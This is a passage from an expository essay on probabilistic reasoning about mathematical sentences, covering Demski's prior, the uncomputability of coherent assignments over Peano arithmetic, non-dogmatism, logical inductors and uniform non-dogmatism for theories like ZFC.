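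Amidei and colleagues also study procedures that replace a rejected axiom with a revised one instead of dropping it. They use one to construct a completion of PA that can still be reached by successive guesses, but no program can bound in advance how many times the guesses will change.

To turn the original procedure into a belief sequence, let P_n(φ) be 1 if the program accepts φ on day n and 0 otherwise. The limit is coherent because it puts all its weight on one completion. But the order of the list determines the probability of every independent sentence. If "not C1" comes first, the program accepts it and never finds a contradiction, so the reasoner ends up certain that PA is inconsistent. Mercier and colleagues point out that conditioning never changes a 0-or-1 assignment. If ψ has probability 1, then P(φ | ψ) = P(φ) for every φ, and if ψ has probability 0, then P(φ | ψ) is 0/0 and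 so undefined.

They suggest mixing several completions, each built from a different starting point. For example, a program could build one completion that starts with C1 and another that starts with "not C1", with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so that P(C1) = 0.9. C2, the sentence that PA with C1 added is consistent, is false in the second completion, and its truth in the first again depends on the order of the list. Its probability is therefore either 0.9 or 0. A finite mixture can't avoid this arbitrariness, because PA has infinitely many completions.

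### Demski's prior

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski chooses the order at random. Eisenstat later simplified this lottery. Demski's version uses weights that favour short sentences and a stricter test, which discards a drawn sentence if Γ and the sentences already kept refute it, even if no truth table shows the contradiction. As before, P(φ) is the chance that φ ends up on the list.

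Each run of this process applies the greedy construction to a random ordering of the sentences. With probability 1, every sentence eventually comes up, so the run produces a completion. P is therefore a coherent mixture of completions. We can also check the conditions for coherence directly. The process keeps every theorem that comes up, because a theorem never contradicts the list, and it never keeps a refutable sentence. If φ and ψ exclude each other, no run keeps both, and a run keeps "φ or ψ" exactly when it keeps one of them, so their probabilities add.

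A small case shows how the axioms affect the probabilities. Suppose the process can draw only A, "not A", B and "not B", each with chance 1/4, and that "A or B" is an axiom. The first draw is always consistent with the axiom, so the process keeps it:

| First draw | What happens to A | Contribution to P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Kept | 1/4 |
| not A | Excluded | 0 |
| B | Still open, with an even chance | 1/8 |
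| not B | Forced by the axiom | 1/4 |

The total is 5/8. Without the axiom, drawing "not B" would leave A with an even chance, and P(A) would be 1/2.

If we start with equal probabilities for the four combinations of truth values and condition on "A or B", A gets probability 2/3, because it is true in two of the three remaining combinations. Demski's process instead gives 1/4 to "A and B" and 3/8 each to "A but not B" and "B but not A", because drawing either "not A" or "not B" first settles both sentences. Both assignments are coherent, so coherence alone doesn't tell us which is better.

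### Approximating the prior

No program can run Demski's process exactly, because it would have to know whether each new sentence is consistent with the list. Demski approximates it with a sampling program that works like this:

1. Start with a time limit t of one step.
2. Draw sentences at random. Keep each one unless a search of t steps finds a contradiction with those already kept. Stop when the list contains φ or "not φ".
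3. Record which of the two it was.
4. Raise t by one and start again with an empty list.

The estimate of P(φ) is the fraction of runs that ended with φ.

Return to the small case, but suppose that "A or B" is a theorem with a long proof, which the program can't find in its first 1,000 runs. In each of those runs A has an even chance, and in every later run its chance is 5/8. On average the estimates develop like this:

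| Runs so far | Runs ending with A | Estimate of P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 6,125 | 0.613 |
| 100,000 | 62,375 | 0.624 |
| 1,000,000 | 624,875 | 0.625 |

A belief sequence shouldn't depend on luck, so a program can replace the random draws with exact probabilities, calculated for each time limit. Garrabrant and colleagues do this in *Inductive Coherence* for a variant that draws programs that print sentences, instead of drawing single sentences. On day n, their algorithm considers every possible outcome of 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each. On day 3, that is 64 bits in total, with about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations.

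The estimates converge because a long enough time limit removes all but a small part of the error. In Demski's process, a run has settled φ once both φ and "not φ" have come up. For any margin ε, a program can calculate a number of draws N within which this happens with probability above 1 − ε. Apart from another small probability, these draws all come from some finite set of sentences. This set has finitely many inconsistent subsets, and each of them has a shortest proof of a contradiction. Once the time limit is long enough to find all these proofs, the program makes no more mistakes about consistency within this set, and the remaining error comes only from the improbable runs that take more than N draws or include sentences outside the set.

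A program can compute everything in this argument except the lengths of the proofs. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* contrasts this with Eisenstat's prior, where the truth-table check always takes a known amount of time, so a program can also bound the error.

The program also cannot determine whether its current estimate is too high or too low. In the small case, the probability of A rises from 1/2 to 5/8 when the program finds that "A or B" is a theorem. If it then finds that "not both A and B" is also a theorem, the probability falls back to 1/2. If it had found only the second theorem, the probability would have fallen from 1/2 to 3/8.

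### Why no program can do better for arithmetic

An assignment P is computable if some program, given any sentence φ and margin ε, outputs a number within ε of P(φ). Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent assignment over PA is computable. Their proof uses the probabilities to find a completion of PA.

Suppose P is coherent and computable. Go through the sentences in order, and let κ be the conjunction of the choices made so far. Start with "1+1=2", which has probability 1. For the next sentence φ,

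P(κ and φ) + P(κ and not φ) = P(κ) > 0,

so at least one of the two probabilities on the left is positive. The program calculates both with smaller and smaller margins until it can confirm that one of them is positive. For example, an estimate of 0.0003 with a margin of 0.0001 shows that the true value is at least 0.0002. The program then adds φ or "not φ" to κ accordingly and moves on to the next sentence. It never has to determine whether a probability is exactly 0, which might take forever.

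These choices are consistent with PA. A proof that PA contradicts them would use only finitely many of them, and the conjunction of those would have probability 0, but every conjunction the program builds has positive probability. The choices also include every theorem of PA, since the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the program can never choose it. The program has therefore computed a completion of PA. It would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, and the self-referential sentence σ from the discussion of trolls shows that no program can do this.

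A shorter proof doesn't use the addition condition. If P were computable, we could calculate P(φ) to within 1/4 and answer "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The answer would be "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, which is again impossible. Dropping the addition condition would therefore not make the probabilities computable, as long as theorems still have probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0.

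The longer proof also shows how hard a coherent limit must be to compute. A program that could look up the values of P could compute a completion, and a completion is itself a coherent assignment, so the easiest coherent limits are exactly as hard to compute as the easiest completions. The greedy completion is not among the easiest. Amidei and colleagues report that each set Magari's procedure can reach is exactly as hard to compute as some set whose members a program can list. Together with a theorem of M. M. Arslanov, this implies that a program with access to the greedy completion of PA could decide which programs stop. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that PA has other completions that would not let a program decide this. Those completions are still not computable, but a program can make successive guesses that converge to them.

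The result depends on how much arithmetic the theory contains. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, proves or disproves every sentence in its language, and a program can determine which. Its only coherent assignment is therefore computable.

### Bounds from one side

A designer might accept something weaker than computability, such as a program that prints increasing lower bounds for P(φ). The bounds would converge to P(φ), but nobody could tell how close they were at any point.

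Approximating a coherent assignment from below is no easier than computing it. Since P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1, a lower bound for "not φ" gives an upper bound for φ. If the program has found lower bounds of 0.60 for φ and 0.37 for "not φ", then P(φ) lies between 0.60 and 0.63. The lower bounds for the two sentences converge to values that add up to 1, so this gap shrinks to zero. A program can run until the gap is smaller than any given margin, which makes P computable, contrary to the theorem. The same argument works for upper bounds.

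The process that keeps a sentence's probability at 0 until it finds a proof does approach its limit from below, because its probabilities never fall. The argument doesn't apply to it because its probabilities violate the addition rule. A reasoner who prefers belief functions to coherent probabilities can therefore have guaranteed lower bounds, although her probabilities are still not computable.

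The possibilities for PA are these:

| What a program can supply | Coherent limit? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates with any required accuracy | Impossible | – |
| Lower bounds that converge | Impossible | Waiting at 0 for a proof, which violates addition |
| Guesses that converge, with no known date | Possible | Greedy completion, Demski's prior, a logical inductor's limit |

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that even the last row excludes the assignment proposed by Hutter and colleagues, which no program can approximate in the limit. A program's successive guesses also cannot converge to probabilities that are coherent over PA and satisfy the Gaifman condition.

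### Are limit-computable probabilities useless?

Mercier and colleagues regard their theorem as bad news for inductive logic, the attempt to describe scientific reasoning with probabilities on sentences. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demands that such a logic have a language rich enough for science and probabilities accessible to the people or machines using it. They conclude that limit-computable probabilities fail the second demand, because nobody can tell at any finite stage how close an estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. They argue that such probabilities are as useless to finite reasoners as ones that arithmetic can't define.

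Mercier and colleagues anticipate the reply that statisticians also rely on long-run results. A statistician who estimates the bias of a coin from 10,000 independent tosses can calculate that the observed frequency will be within about one percentage point of the right value 95 per cent of the time. Mercier and colleagues accept long-run arguments that come with a reasonable rate of convergence, but limit-computable probabilities have no such rate. The same problem affects conditional probabilities. If P is limit-computable and P(ψ) is positive, then P(φ | ψ) is also limit-computable, but nobody can tell how accurate the current estimate is.

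In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild, one of the three, argues that rationality can't require real agents to do what no computable agent could do even in principle. This general standard makes the criticism more serious. He means it as a middle way between theories of ideal reasoners, which count every human as irrational, and theories that adjust the requirements to each person's memory and speed. By this standard, nobody is irrational for having incoherent probabilities about arithmetic today.

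Advocates of coherence in the limit can accept that. Garrabrant and colleagues require the method for assigning and refining probabilities to be computable, and the beliefs it approaches to be coherent. When the reasoner needs a probability on day n, she uses P_n(φ), which her program calculates exactly, so she never has to look up P_∞(φ). Convergence to a coherent limit is a property of the program, which she can run without knowing the limit. The greedy procedure, Demski's approximation and the logical induction algorithm all show that a computable agent can meet this requirement, so the requirement passes Lopez-Wild's test.

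This shows that the requirement can be met, but it doesn't answer the objection that meeting it does little good in the meantime. *Inductive Coherence* raises the same objection to its own subject, pointing out that an approximation can assign arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a computation until it has run the computation. For example, a reasoner who assigns 97% probability to "this digit is a 7" until she computes the digit can have the same limit as one who assigns it 10%, so the limit can't show which reasoner is better.

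Mercier and colleagues are therefore right that a limit-computable assignment alone gives no guidance today, but the computable sequence leading to it may still be useful. The betting test distinguishes the two reasoners by their daily prices. A designer needs to judge the daily probabilities directly, and coherence in the limit can be only one of the requirements.

Requiring a computable rate of convergence as well would not help, because no belief sequence whose limit is coherent over PA can have one. If a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and margin, a day after which P_n(φ) stays within that margin of P_∞(φ), it could compute P_∞(φ) to any accuracy by calculating P_n(φ) for a later day, which is impossible because no coherent assignment over PA is computable.

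Mercier and colleagues suggest a compromise along these lines. They require only that someone who has learned A and "if A, then B" can conclude B, which means P(B | A and (if A, then B)) = 1, without having to know every theorem in advance. Eisenstat's prior already satisfies this condition whenever the conditional probability is defined, because it obeys the laws for "and", "or" and "not". A program can also calculate the prior's probabilities to a known accuracy, both at the start and after any finite number of announced theorems. Every announced theorem gets probability 1, so if the deductive process eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with respect to PA, although the distance to that limit remains unknown.

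The compromise is still demanding. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* objects that a prior obeying all the laws for "and", "or" and "not" leaves no room for uncertainty about very complicated combinations of sentences. If a formula built from 200 sentences is true in every row of its truth table, such a prior must give it probability 1 from the start. But the table has about 10^60 rows, so someone who can't find a shortcut may reasonably be unsure whether the formula is true in all of them.

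## Keeping unprovable sentences away from 0 and 1

Coherence allows a reasoner to end up certain of C1, the sentence that PA is consistent, and it equally allows her to end up certain that C1 is false. The trial-and-error procedure in the previous section always does one or the other, depending on the order of its list. Non-dogmatism rules out both. It requires, for every sentence φ, that

- if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1;
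- if Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0.

In a coherent limit the two conditions are equivalent, because the probabilities of φ and "not φ" sum to 1 and Γ refutes one exactly when it proves the other. When they hold, only theorems have limiting probability 1 and only refutable sentences have limiting probability 0.

Neither coherence nor non-dogmatism implies the other. The process that keeps a sentence at 0.5 until it finds a proof or a refutation is non-dogmatic but incoherent, while the trial-and-error procedure is coherent but dogmatic. Non-dogmatism also allows probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so a reasoner who ends at 0.999999 for C1 satisfies it.

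### From Carnap to Cromwell's rule

Carnap is the earliest proponent known to Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap considered languages with names for N individuals and a few predicates. A state-description specifies, for every individual and every predicate, whether the predicate applies. Carnap gave the state-descriptions positive numbers that add up to 1, and gave every other sentence the total for the state-descriptions in which it holds. He called these assignments regular. Only a self-contradictory sentence gets 0, because it holds in no state-description.

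The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* considers a language with one predicate, B, and four individuals, which has 16 state-descriptions. The sentence "a and b are both B" holds in four of them, so it has a positive probability as long as every state-description has a positive weight. Requiring positive weights avoids excluding any logical possibility before the evidence comes in.

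Carnap thought regularity far too weak to be useful alone, because it only lets someone calculate new probabilities from ones she already has. He defined probabilities for a language with infinitely many individuals as the limits of those for N individuals as N grows, and these limits can be 0 even if the probability is positive for every N. If all state-descriptions are equally likely, "everything is B" has probability 1/16 with four individuals and 1/1,024 with ten, and the limit is 0, although the sentence is not contradictory. A belief sequence can fail in the same way if it gives a sentence a positive probability every day but those probabilities approach 0.

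The statistician Dennis Lindley named the general principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically true or false. Lindley's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose someone gives this claim a probability of one in a million, and astronauts return with samples that are a billion times more likely if it is true than if it is false. Her odds rise to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. If she had started with a probability of 0, it would have stayed at 0 despite the samples.

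### Why the exception has to be for proofs

Cromwell's rule makes an exception for logical truths and falsehoods, which does little harm for claims about the moon but in mathematics covers most of the cases that the rule should govern. The sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is either a theorem or refutable, so the rule would let a reasoner assign it 0 or 1 without calculating anything. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore extend the rule to logical statements and allow extreme probabilities only for those that someone has proved true or false. The reasoner can apply this exception because she can check whether she has a proof.

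The change also matters for sentences that are true but unprovable. Non-dogmatism over PA rules out Gaifman and Snir's probability of 1 for C1, because PA does not prove C1. The usual axioms of set theory do prove it, so a reasoner who takes those axioms as her Γ should assign C1 probability 1 in the limit. Provability depends on the axioms, so a designer who thinks C1 deserves certainty can choose stronger ones. By Gödel's theorem, other sentences will still be independent of those axioms, such as the consistency of set theory if she chooses the set theory axioms.

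The definition above applies the extended rule only to the limits of a belief sequence. A daily version would instead forbid assigning 0 or 1 on day n to any sentence that nobody has proved or refuted by then. Which version a designer should choose depends on why certainty without proof is bad.

### What is wrong with certainty

The usual argument against assigning these sentences 0 or 1 is that learning could never change those probabilities. If P(φ) = 0, then P(φ and t) = 0 for every t, so P(φ | t) = 0 whenever P(t) is positive. Likewise, a probability of 1 stays at 1. Richard Jeffrey's more flexible rule, designed for uncertain evidence, does not help. Suppose a glimpse in poor light raises someone's probability for t from 0.5 to 0.7. Her new probability for φ is 0.7 × P(φ | t) + 0.3 × P(φ | not t), which is still 0.

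This is a strong objection to a reasoner who learns by conditioning, but a logical inductor doesn't learn that way. It can assign φ probability 0 one day and 0.9 the next. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask only that its beliefs not be stuck at 0 or 1. Even this requirement needs further support when φ is independent. PA never proves C1, so the deductive process will never show a reasoner whose probability for C1 tends to 0 that she was wrong, and any harm from her certainty must come from something else.

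One possible harm arises when she wants to adopt a new axiom ψ to which she has given probability 0. Nielsen (2019) points out in *Essays on Learning and Induction* that P(φ and ψ)/P(ψ) is undefined when P(ψ) = 0, so someone who learns by conditioning can never learn ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues cite as an advantage of non-dogmatism that the reasoner can condition on any sentence that Γ does not refute and get coherent beliefs. In the earlier example, C1 had probability 0.9 and C2, the sentence that PA with C1 added is consistent, had probability 0.7. Adopting C1 raises the probability of C2 to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Adopting "not C2" instead lowers the probability of C1 to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

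Giving ψ a positive probability every day doesn't guarantee that the probability of φ given ψ converges. Suppose P_n(ψ) = 1/n, while P_n(φ and ψ) is 0.2/n on even days and 0.8/n on odd days. Both probabilities converge to 0, but their ratio, which is the reasoner's probability for φ given the new axiom ψ, alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. If P_n(ψ) has a positive limit and P_n(φ and ψ) converges, the ratio converges too. This argument therefore supports a requirement on limits, even for a reasoner who revises her daily beliefs by some other method.

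She could avoid the difficulty by starting a new belief sequence with ψ among the axioms, but she would then have to redo her earlier work. She could also treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum studied axioms for such probabilities in 1940. They can be defined even when the condition has probability 0, but the designer has to supply them separately, since the ordinary probabilities no longer determine them. The argument from new axioms therefore shows that dogmatism creates extra work, but not that it is irrational.

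The remaining argument does not depend on how the reasoner revises her beliefs. If P_∞(C1) = 1, she gives no weight to completions in which C1 is false, although Γ does not exclude them. In the extreme case, the trial-and-error procedure, she chooses one completion out of infinitely many solely because of the order of a list. A mathematician does seem to have excellent reasons for believing C1, such as her understanding of what the axioms of PA mean, but these are reasons for accepting a stronger Γ. As long as the reasoner has only PA to rely on, she cannot justify certainty about C1. This is the best argument for non-dogmatism, and it too concerns limiting beliefs, since a temporary 0 that she later corrects does not commit her to a completion.

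### A dollar spent on ever cheaper shares

Logical inductors satisfy the requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by assuming that the price of φ tends to 0 even though Γ does not refute φ, and describing a trader who would then profit. The trader starts with one dollar and buys one share of φ when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on.

| Shares bought | Price of the latest share | Total spent | Worth if φ is true |
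|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 50 cents | below $0.50 | $1 |
| 2 | below 25 cents | below $0.75 | $2 |
| 3 | below 12.5 cents | below $0.875 | $3 |
| 10 | below 0.1 cents | below $1 | $10 |
| 20 | below 0.0001 cents | below $1 | $20 |

Since the price tends to 0, it eventually falls below every threshold, and the number of shares grows without limit. The total cost stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1, so the trader can't lose more than a dollar in any world. Since Γ never refutes φ, a world in which φ is true remains possible every day, and in that world the trader's net worth has no upper bound. The trader therefore exploits the market, which no efficient trader can do to a logical inductor. So P_∞(φ) > 0. If Γ does not prove φ, the same argument shows that P_∞(not φ) > 0, and since the limit is coherent, P_∞(φ) < 1.

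Gradual thresholds keep the orders continuous, as in the convergence proof. The trader buys all of its first share only at 25 cents or less, and buys a part that shrinks to zero as the price rises from 25 to 50 cents. Each share still costs no more than its threshold, and the trader completes every purchase as the price tends to 0.

The trader doesn't exploit a market whose price for φ is reasonable. If the price falls steadily to 3 cents and stays there, the trader buys five shares and stops, because the next threshold is about 1.6 cents. Its gains therefore can't exceed $5. The price of a refutable sentence can still go to 0. Once the process has published enough to refute φ, the shares are worthless in every open world, and the trader has lost up to a dollar.

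Non-dogmatism depends on the fact that exploitation requires unlimited gains in only some open worlds. The traders in the proofs of convergence and coherence make money in every open world, but the buyer of cheap shares makes money only in those where φ is true. If φ is independent, no proof will ever show that these include the actual world. A test that banned only guaranteed gains would therefore permit dogmatism, such as always pricing C1 at 0 and "not C1" at 1, even though anyone could collect a free share of C1 every day.

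Non-dogmatism is easier to prove for Demski's prior. If Γ does not refute φ and the process draws φ first, it keeps φ. The probability of φ is therefore at least the chance of drawing φ first, which is positive for every sentence.

### Why one day's beliefs prove nothing

The theorem about logical inductors concerns only limits. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market can assign probability 0 to every sentence on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, because nonsense prices on finitely many days don't stop it from meeting the criterion.

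To see why, suppose some trader exploited the altered market. We could then build a second trader that placed the same orders in the original market. The two markets have the same prices from day 24 on, so the traders' net worths can differ only by what they gained or lost in the first 23 days. A trader might buy 1,000 shares of "1+1=2" for nothing on day 23 and be $1,000 richer, but it can do this only once. Because the difference is fixed, the second trader's gains would still be unlimited and its losses limited. It would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible.

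The proof is complicated by the fact that a trader's orders may depend on old prices forever. For example, a trader might buy a number of shares every day equal to the price of φ on day 23. In the altered market that price is 0, so the trader never buys anything, while in the original market it might buy half a share a day. The proof therefore writes the altered prices for the first 23 days into the new trader's program, which uses them in place of the real ones.

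Logical inductors therefore need not obey the daily version of Cromwell's rule. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct breaks it every day, since it gives all but finitely many sentences probability 0. They describe a logical inductor as able to jump to an unwarranted conclusion, such as complete certainty that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, but always correcting itself later. Conversely, a sequence can obey the daily rule without exception and still fail the requirement. Four possible sequences for C1 show the difference:

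| Probability of C1 on day n | Ever exactly 0 or 1? | Limit | Non-dogmatic about C1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on day 23, otherwise 0.9 | yes | 0.9 | yes |
| 0 until day 1,000,000, then 0.5 | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| 1/(n+1) | no | 0 | no |
| 1 − 1/(n+1) | no | 1 | no |

Someone testing a process has to establish the limit of its probabilities, and no finite record can show this, even one containing a million 0s. For example, the sequences 1/(n+1) and 0.001 + 1/(n+1) both seem to be approaching 0 on day 100, when they are about 0.010 and 0.011. By day 1,000,000 the difference is obvious, but if the second sequence tended to 0.000000001 instead of 0.001, the two would still look much alike. If she knows that a probability converges and is 0 on infinitely many days, she can conclude that its limit is 0. Otherwise she needs a proof about the program.

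A designer can't check the independent sentences one at a time, because no program can list them all. A useful proof shows that every sentence has a positive lower bound on its probability unless Γ refutes it, as the short argument for Demski's prior does. Eisenstat's reasoner gives φ a probability of at least its weight μ(φ) every day until a truth table shows that the published theorems contradict φ. A process can therefore satisfy both the daily rule and the limit requirement, and a designer who expects to use the probabilities on day 23 has good reason to want both.

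Being able to change prices on finitely many days also helps in proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to show that conditioning a logical inductor over Γ on a sentence ψ that Γ does not refute gives a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added. Conditioning divides by the price of ψ, which may be 0 on some days. Because that price has a positive limit, this happens on only finitely many days. They change the prices on those days before dividing, and the market remains a logical inductor.

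### Sentences are countable, but completions are not

Philosophers debate a similar requirement, usually called regularity, that everything possible should have positive probability. Easwaran (2014) explains that what regularity requires depends on the kind of possibility involved. This might be logical possibility, metaphysical possibility, or whatever an agent's own beliefs leave open. For non-dogmatism, the possible sentences are those that Γ does not refute.

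A common objection is that regularity rules out ordinary probabilities. Lin gives the example of a coin whose bias could be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The chance that the bias lies between 0.3 and 0.5 is 0.2, the length of the interval. A single value such as 0.4 is an interval of length 0, so its probability is 0, even though it could be the true bias.

Any distribution over uncountably many possibilities has this problem. Fewer than 10 mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a probability above 1/10, fewer than 100 can each have one above 1/100, and so on. Every positive probability is above one of these thresholds, so we can list all the possibilities with positive probability by taking those above 1/10 first, then those above 1/100, and so on. No list can contain all of an uncountable set of possibilities, so most of them must have probability 0.

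PA has uncountably many completions. After any finite number of consistent choices, Gödel's theorem guarantees another sentence that can be consistently added or denied, so there are as many completions as infinite sequences of coin tosses. No probability distribution can give each completion a positive probability. But there are only countably many sentences, since each is a finite string of symbols, so this argument doesn't rule out giving a positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA.

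Pruss (2019) uses this fact in *Regularity* to defend regularity for everything a language can describe. In the proof, we list the possible events that the language can describe, choose one point in each, and give the nth point weight 1/2^n, so every event on the list has positive probability. For sentences, the points are completions of Γ. If φ_n is the nth sentence that Γ does not refute, we choose a completion in which φ_n is true and give it weight 1/2^n.

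No program can list exactly the sentences that Γ does not refute, but trial and error gives the same result. A program lists all sentences and, for each φ_n, runs a separate copy of the trial-and-error procedure with φ_n at the head of its list. If Γ does not refute φ_n, that copy settles on a completion in which φ_n is true. Otherwise, the copy drops φ_n and settles on some other completion. On day n the program runs the first n copies, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the copies that currently accept it. These probabilities converge because the copies after the Nth have a total weight of only 1/2^N. The limit is non-dogmatic, and it is coherent because it is a mixture of completions.

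Non-dogmatism is therefore compatible with everything required so far, and easy to satisfy. This process is still a poor guide to mathematics, because the probability it assigns to C1 depends on an arbitrary list. Hutter and colleagues also build probabilities on sentences from probabilities on interpretations of the language. They call their version of non-dogmatism for sentences the Cournot condition.

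The requirement makes the limit harder to compute. Someone who could look up the values of a coherent, non-dogmatic P_∞ over PA could decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by searching for a proof of φ while checking whether P_∞(φ) is below 1. They could then also decide which programs halt. Some completions of PA do not contain enough information to do this, so a non-dogmatic limit is always harder to compute than the easiest coherent ones.

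### How much positive probability is enough

Some defenders of regularity have tried to extend it to uncountable cases with infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that this fails if the set of possibilities is large enough for the chosen number system. The proof covers the hyperreal numbers, a standard system with infinitesimals, and holds even under much weaker laws of probability. Defenders can answer that for any given set of possibilities, a larger number system will work. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that science doesn't need infinitesimals, because ordinary probabilities can be regular enough for the cases that arise in practice.

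Non-dogmatism requires a positive real probability, and an infinitesimal is not enough. Lin shows this with someone who wonders whether all ravens are black. She assigns probability 1/2 to the first exception being the first raven she sees, 1/4 to its being the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on, which leaves only an infinitesimal for there being no exception. After she sees 30 black ravens, the remaining possible exceptions have a total prior probability of about one in a billion, but this is still infinitely larger than her prior probability that all ravens are black. No finite number of black ravens can make that hypothesis more likely than not. If she had given it a prior probability of one in a billion, 30 black ravens would have raised it to about an even chance.

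A further requirement would be a single positive lower bound on the probability of every possible sentence. Nielsen calls a requirement of this kind strong regularity, and derives an argument for it from convergence. A troll can keep the probabilities of a reasoner who updates by conditioning swinging only by making the joint probability of its announcements arbitrarily small, and a common lower bound would prevent that. Nielsen acknowledges that many people will find the requirement unacceptably strong.

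In arithmetic, every sentence that PA doesn't refute can have its own positive floor, but no single positive floor works for all of them. Let C3 be the sentence that PA with C1 and C2 added is consistent, and define C4, C5 and so on in the same way. The sentences "C1 but not C2", "C2 but not C3" and so on are mutually exclusive, because each C implies all the earlier ones. If the theorems of PA are true, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA refutes none of these sentences. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so their floors must shrink towards 0.

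## Giving consistent theories a positive probability

A reasoner can keep the probability of every independent sentence away from 0 and 1 and still end up certain that the axioms of set theory are not all true. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation of mathematics, has infinitely many axioms, because its replacement principle has a separate axiom for every formula that defines a function. No single sentence can contain them all, so a requirement on single sentences may not keep the probability of the whole theory above 0.

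### Infinitely many axioms at even odds

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem by taking pure logic as Γ, in a language with a symbol "∈" that Γ says nothing about. Suppose a reasoner gives each axiom of ZFC probability 1/2 and treats the axioms as independent. The first n axioms together then have probability 2^−n, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten axioms and about 1 in 10^30 for a hundred. Every finite conjunction has a positive probability, but the infinitely many axioms together have probability 0. Because the reasoner treats the axioms as independent, she still gives the next one probability 1/2 after accepting a thousand of them.

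The axioms of ZFC are not independent of one another, but a mixture of completions like the one in the previous section does give a counterexample. It contains one completion for each sentence φ_n that Γ does not refute. Richard Montague proved in 1961 that no consistent sentence in the language of "∈" alone implies every axiom of ZFC. For each φ_n we can therefore choose a completion in which φ_n is true and some axiom of ZFC is false. This mixture is coherent and non-dogmatic, but gives ZFC probability 0.

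The gap depends partly on the language. Stephen Kleene showed in 1952 that, with some extra predicate symbols, a single sentence can imply all the axioms of a theory like PA or ZFC. If the language has enough extra symbols, a coherent and non-dogmatic limit must give that sentence a positive probability, and must give the theory at least the same probability. This doesn't help with theories that use infinitely many symbols, such as a theory about an endless series of observations, each with its own symbol.

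### One floor for a whole theory

Uniform non-dogmatism closes the gap in every language. It requires that for any listable sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, ... that are all consistent together with Γ, there is a number ε > 0 such that

P_∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n.

For ZFC, let φ_n be the conjunction of the first n axioms. The probability of φ_n can fall as n grows, but never below a fixed ε > 0. In a coherent limit, the completions that make every axiom true therefore have a total weight of at least ε. Different theories can have different values of ε.

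Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with the first formal statement of the requirement that consistent theories get positive probability, but they think Savage and Hacking had already assumed it implicitly in 1967 in discussing reasoners with sensible beliefs about arbitrary claims of arithmetic. Demski defines the probability of an infinite set of sentences as the chance that his random process eventually lists all of them.

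A positive lower bound on a theory's probability also makes the reasoner learn from its axioms. Suppose all the axioms together have probability 1/1,000 and she conditions on them one at a time. She can give the next axiom a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times, because ten such steps would bring the joint probability to 1/1,024 or less. With 0.99 in place of 1/2, the number of exceptions is larger but still finite, so she eventually becomes almost certain of each new axiom before she sees it.

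The requirement covers every consistent listable theory, including ones that nobody believes. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, so it must have positive probability.

### Countably many theories

We can in principle give all these theories positive weights. Each listable theory has a program that lists it, and programs are finite texts, so there are only countably many such theories. We can therefore mix completions as in the previous section, using one completion for each theory consistent with Γ.

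A program can again approach such a mixture by trial and error. For each listing program p, it runs a copy of the greedy procedure that treats p's output so far as additional axioms. If p's list is consistent with Γ, the copy settles on a completion of both. Otherwise, the copy eventually finds a contradiction, drops the whole list and continues with Γ alone. A weighted mixture of these copies converges to a coherent limit that satisfies uniform non-dogmatism.

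*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a version of Demski's prior based on a similar idea, which Demski developed with Benja Fallenstein and a third researcher. This version draws random programs that list sentences, and keeps a list only if all of it is consistent with the axioms and everything already kept. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes assigning positive probability to PA's infinite list of axioms as the main advance over the 2012 version.

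If every consistent theory has a positive probability, nobody can compute the probabilities to a known accuracy. A program that lists sentences and has positive weight may print φ tomorrow or in a billion years, and there is no general limit on how long we might have to wait. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* considers this a fundamental obstacle, but argues that a reasoner can do without the positive weight. She needs to trust a program more after checking many of its outputs, and she can learn to do so using tests that accept or reject a finite list within a known time. This is a sensible choice for a designer who needs error bounds, but a reasoner who conditions on the axioms themselves is no longer guaranteed to converge if their joint probability is 0.

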